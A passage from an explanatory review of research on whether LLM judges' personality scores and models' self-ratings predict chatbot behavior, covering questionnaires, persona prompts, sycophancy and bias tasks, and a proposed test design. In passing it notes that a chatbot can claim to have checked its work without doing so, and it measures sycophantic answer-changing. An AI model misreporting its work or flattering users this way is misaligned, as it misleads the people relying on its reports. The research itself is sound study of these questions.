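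Quality is the most serious problem, because a reply that finds the duplicate rows is better than one that doesn't. A judge might reward it on every trait, and then the behavior effect would measure how much the judge liked the reply. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* shows how misleading this can be. Before any labels were added, most judges seemed to favor their own work, but the preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the work and each judge's severity.

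The judge's severity doesn't affect this comparison, since adding ten points to every reply leaves the word and behavior effects unchanged. To control for quality, the researchers could add an equally useful reply that shows a different trait, such as one that suggests an original way to chart the figures. They could also ask the judge to score traits unrelated to careful checking. If finding duplicate rows raised the Extraversion score as much as the Conscientiousness score, the judge would be rewarding good work in general.

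The trait words need the same treatment, because a word like "meticulous" is also a compliment. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached labels to two responses in identically worded sentences, then swapped them. A trait experiment could do the same by adding "I'm a meticulous assistant" to one reply and "I'm a sociable assistant" to the other, then swapping the adjectives. If both adjectives raised the Conscientiousness score equally, the judge would be responding to self-praise rather than to the word's meaning.

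## Do scores predict what a model does?

A company that scores its chatbot for conscientiousness usually wants to know how the chatbot will handle the next spreadsheet. If the score reflects behavior, it should predict behavior in new situations, at least roughly. But a score based on vocabulary should mainly predict the words the chatbot will use, because a chatbot that calls itself meticulous will probably do so again whether or not it checks its work. On the meaning view, trait claims can improve predictions of behavior, but only if models that make them tend to act accordingly.

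Most research on predicting what a model does has tested models' self-descriptions rather than judges' scores. It can still help show how much weight a judge should give to a trait claim.

### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Earlier studies gave models questionnaires written for people. If the answers didn't predict behavior, the Big Five might have been the wrong set of traits for chatbots. To address this, Contreras wrote items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The pool had 60 multiple-choice scenarios and 240 statements to rate from 1 to 5. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one of them.

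To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor. One asked for restaurant recommendations in a way that invited strong opinions without requiring them. Every model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 replies. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies on five statements, one per factor, but no judge rated models from its own company. 151 people also rated 300 of the replies on the same statements.

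The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | High scorers | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Withhold their own judgment | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Are cautious, refuse more | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Are original and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
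| Verbosity | Add disclaimers and extras | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

People and judges broadly agreed on how the models differed in behavior, but the models' self-ratings matched neither well. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this for Guardedness, the trait people rated most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Of the self-ratings, Verbosity matched the human ratings best, but it correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

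With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise. Their 95% intervals extend roughly 0.35 to 0.45 on either side, so the true correlation for Verbosity could be zero or quite strong. The average over the five factors, 0.09, is more precise, with an upper limit of 0.18.

The requests may also have hidden a real relationship, because most gave a model little reason to be guarded. On the four requests meant to bring out Guardedness, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.35 instead of −0.14, but the 0.35 is based on only six to nine human ratings per model.

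The questionnaire's scoring key reverses all 29 Responsiveness items and all 26 Deference items, so a model gets a high score only by disagreeing with them. One Responsiveness item is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", while another describes nearly the opposite, following instructions "exactly as stated". A model that tends to disagree with statements in general would therefore look responsive on this scale. Contreras warns that a tendency to agree may have made the scales look more consistent than they are.

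The models also ranked quite differently on the scenarios than on the statements. The average correlation between the two formats was −0.07, even though they covered the same tendencies. If a model's self-description changes this much with the format of the question, we shouldn't expect it to predict behavior well.

For Responsiveness, self-ratings agreed better with the judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). Contreras tested whether a single underlying quality could explain all three sets of scores. If it did, the correlation between self-ratings and people should be at least the product of the other two:

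0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31

The observed 0.18 is lower, though with 25 models the difference could be chance. Contreras suggests that training may give models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, validating a judge against models' self-ratings could show good agreement even if neither the judge nor the self-ratings matched what people see.

### Which traits judges and people see alike

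Contreras also compared judges' and people's ratings reply by reply on the 300 replies that both had rated. The correlation ranged from 0.14 for Deference to 0.60 for Guardedness. The table gives intraclass correlations, another measure of agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means none. The figures for people are for the average rating of a reply, while the figures for judges are for a single judge's rating.

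| Factor | What raters had to decide about the AI | Among people | Among judges | Judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | Whether it held back from engaging | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | Whether it gave more information than requested | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness | Whether it responded to the user's specific situation | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Boldness | Whether it took an original approach | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
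| Deference | Whether it deferred instead of offering its own judgment | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

One possible explanation is that concrete traits are easier to judge. A reader can point to the sentence where a chatbot declines a request, but judging whether a reply is deferential depends on what the reader thinks the chatbot should have said. The traits at the top and bottom of the table fit this explanation.

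The traits in the middle of the ordering fit less well. Responsiveness seems fairly abstract, yet judges and people agreed about it almost as much as about Verbosity. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, agreement was higher for Responsiveness (0.62) and Boldness (0.57) than for Verbosity (0.53). A concrete cue can also mislead a judge, since judges' Verbosity ratings follow the length of a reply much more closely than people's do. Contreras calls the ordering "descriptive rather than interpretive", which is reasonable because it covers only five traits and nobody rated how concrete they are.

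Disagreement among people accounts for part of the difference between traits. No set of scores can be expected to correlate with noisy ratings at more than the square root of their reliability. Dividing by that limit gives a rough estimate of how well the judges would agree with noise-free human ratings:

Deference: 0.14 / √0.20 ≈ 0.31

Guardedness: 0.60 / √0.43 ≈ 0.91

The gap remains large, so the judges' difficulty with Deference is probably not just a result of inconsistent human raters.

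All of these figures may be too high for ordinary use. Contreras chose the 300 replies so that low, middle and high judge scores were all well represented, and a wider range of scores makes a correlation stronger. If r is the correlation among ordinary replies and the selection multiplies the standard deviation of the judges' scores by u, the new correlation is approximately:

r(wide) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

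If the selection had increased the spread by half, for example, a correlation of 0.45 among ordinary replies would have appeared as 0.60. Selection inflates correlations more in studies that keep only extreme cases.

A direct test of concreteness would ask about the same trait in more or less concrete words. Raters could read the same set of replies and decide whether the chatbot "was careful", "checked the figures" or "recomputed the total". Semin and Fiedler found that people expect adjectives to cause more disagreement than verbs, which suggests that raters would agree most on "recomputed the total".

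### Persona prompts and behavioral tasks

*The Personality Illusion* compared self-ratings with behavior on four tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking:** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
- **Social bias:** The model pairs names or terms for different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** The model answers factual questions and states its confidence, then states its confidence again on review. The researchers check whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether it stays the same.
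- **Sycophancy:** The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's conflicting opinion. The researchers record whether it changes its answer.

Twelve models did these tasks and filled in the BFI-44 and a self-regulation questionnaire. About 24% of the links between a self-rated trait and a behavior were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better than chance, with 82% of all its links in the expected direction.

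The researchers then gave models an agreeable or self-regulated persona and used logistic regression to detect the persona from self-ratings or behavior. The ranges in the table cover three ways of writing each persona. In the last column, a value of 1 means a higher score does not change the odds of a persona.

| Persona | Measure | Regression coefficient | Odds multiplied by, per standard deviation |
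|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-rated agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.38 |
| Self-regulated | Self-rated self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.22 |

The personas changed self-ratings greatly but had "little or inconsistent" effect on behavior. At least one wording of the agreeable persona did have a statistically significant effect on sycophancy.

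The questionnaire scores seem to reflect the wording shared by the personas and the questionnaires. The researchers built the personas from trait keywords, and the questionnaires use similar words, so a model can give consistent answers without any change in how it acts. The self-regulation persona raised self-rated conscientiousness more than self-rated self-regulation, which might be expected if the model was following associations between words.

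The tasks may also have been a poor test of the personas. An agreeable person can be kind and cooperative without giving up a moral opinion when someone disagrees. Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, point out that personality only weakly predicts people's behavior on such tasks. They also blame the personas for being only a sentence long.

In their own experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the questionnaire results of 290 real people into much richer descriptions of about 1,000 words each. GPT-4.1 played the person described and told a life story, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored without seeing the description. On average, the scores correlated at 0.75 with the people's own questionnaire results. No sentence in the stories came close to copying a questionnaire item, but each story contained about eight self-descriptions that overlapped with the items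 in theme. These trait claims could account for part of the correlation.

Wigler and colleagues also had models rate the stories and the same people's real conversations on ten features, including warmth, humor and dominance. For nine of the ten, ratings of the stories correlated significantly with ratings of the conversations. This is better evidence than a match between two questionnaires, because it connects the stories with how people talked. However, the persona descriptions included biographical facts taken from those conversations, which could have made the stories and conversations more similar. The result also doesn't show that a model with a rich persona would behave differently in a card game.

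### Broad traits and specific intentions

Kocielnik and colleagues tried a different remedy by asking models about the particular behavior being tested. They based their questions on the theory of planned behavior, according to which the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform it in that setting.

These specific self-ratings predicted behavior well on some tasks but not others. The first two columns of figures in the table show how strongly the ratings correlated with behavior, depending on whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. The last column shows how similar a model's behavior was in the two arrangements.

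| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The honesty figures use the model's attitude toward well-calibrated confidence, and the other figures use intentions. On the first three tasks, the best correlation for any Big Five trait was 0.07, even in the same conversation.

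The sycophancy result shows that a questionnaire can cause the behavior it seems to predict. One version asked models about using independent judgment, and another asked about deferring when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tend to adopt a policy they have just been asked to evaluate. When models answered the questionnaire in a separate conversation, their self-ratings stayed similar, but their behavior changed and no longer correlated with those ratings.

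For implicit bias, stronger self-reported intentions to be unbiased correlated with more stereotyped answers. A researcher could therefore use the self-ratings to predict stereotyping fairly well, but only by knowing that the relationship is the reverse of what the ratings suggest.

Self-ratings of a specific intention did better than broad traits, but they are not a general solution. When the tasks were combined, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a positive correlation across separate conversations.

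These findings don't directly contradict those of Contreras. Contreras asked whether models that rate themselves higher than other models also behave differently from them. Kocielnik and colleagues mainly compared each model with itself under different settings, such as different system prompts. But they also report that differences in self-ratings between models correlated with differences in behavior, which Contreras mostly did not find. The studies used different questionnaires and measured different behaviors, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

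The poor results for broad traits are also partly to be expected, because a trait is a tendency over many occasions. Suppose a chatbot's carefulness on any two occasions correlates at 0.10. Even a perfect measure of its general carefulness could then correlate at no more than √0.10, or 0.32, with what it does on one occasion. By the formula for averaged ratings, the average of 40 occasions would have a reliability of 0.82, which raises the limit to 0.90. Repeating the same card game many times doesn't raise the limit in this way, because it measures one kind of situation more precisely instead of sampling new ones.

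### Self-ratings are not judges' scores

These findings don't show that judges' scores fail to predict behavior, because a model can describe itself badly while another model judges its replies well. Song and colleagues' comparison of questionnaire answers with reply probabilities has the same limitation. The judges in Contreras's study rated replies, but Contreras compared their ratings with people's ratings of the same behavior, not with what the rated models did elsewhere.

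Wright and colleagues came closest to a predictive test of judges. In their study, the judges' scores of people's diaries and streams of thought also predicted daily behavior and mental health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan, these included emotions, stress levels, social behavior, and whether people had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment.

Some of those outcomes may appear in the texts themselves. A person who mentions a stressful week or a therapy appointment gives the judge direct information about stress or treatment, so the judge can predict these outcomes without an accurate view of the person's personality. The result also may not extend to chatbots. A person's diary and later behavior come from the same life, whereas a company can change how a chatbot talks about itself by editing one line of its prompt.

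Prompting alone may not give the best personality scores. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments* compared several automated ways of scoring people's open-ended answers about personality. All had some validity, but language models without task-specific training did worst.

### How to test a judge's predictions

A proper test would score one set of texts and then measure what the same chatbots do in different situations. For conscientiousness, it might go like this:

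1. Researchers collect replies from many chatbots to ordinary requests, and a judge scores each chatbot's replies for conscientiousness.
2. The researchers give the chatbots new tasks on other subjects, each with several opportunities to be careful. One might be a conference schedule with two talks in the same room, and another a recipe to scale up for 40 guests.
3. People who haven't seen the judge's scores record specific acts, such as whether the chatbot checked for conflicts. They use logs of what it did where possible, because a chatbot can say it checked without doing so.
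4. The researchers calculate how often each chatbot took an opportunity to be careful, and correlate this with the judge's scores.

This follows Buss and Craik's approach of counting acts. It also avoids the problem with the sycophancy questionnaire, because a chatbot never sees the judge's score, so the score can't influence its later behavior.

The researchers should also count trait claims in both sets of replies. If the judge's scores predicted claims in the new replies but not careful acts, that would be strong evidence for the vocabulary view. If they predicted careful acts, we would still need to know whether the judge had used anything besides the claims. A partial correlation can help answer this by estimating how strongly scores (S) and acts (A) are related among chatbots that make equally many claims (C):

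r(S, A given C) = (r(S, A) − r(S, C) × r(C, A)) / √((1 − r(S, C)²) × (1 − r(C, A)²))

Suppose the scores correlate at 0.40 with careful acts and at 0.70 with claims. If claims correlate at 0.50 with careful acts, the partial correlation between scores and careful acts, controlling for claims, is only 0.08. A program that counted claims would predict conduct better than the judge does. If claims correlate at 0.10 with careful acts, the partial correlation is 0.46, so the scores must reflect something besides claims that predicts careful acts. Human readers should score the original replies too, to show how much one could reasonably predict from them.

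Ability is a more difficult confound. A more capable chatbot will catch more scheduling conflicts even if it is no more careful, and its original replies will probably also impress the judge. The researchers could reduce this problem by using only errors that every chatbot finds when told to look for them. The new tasks would then measure whether a chatbot looks without being told.

The test would need more chatbots than most studies have used. If there were no real relationship, the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.2 across 25 chatbots and 0.1 across 100. Researchers could get more variety by giving the same models different system prompts, although versions of one model are not fully independent. Those prompts should describe procedures, such as checking totals before replying, and leave out words like "meticulous". Otherwise the judge might only be detecting words the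 chatbots had copied from their instructions.
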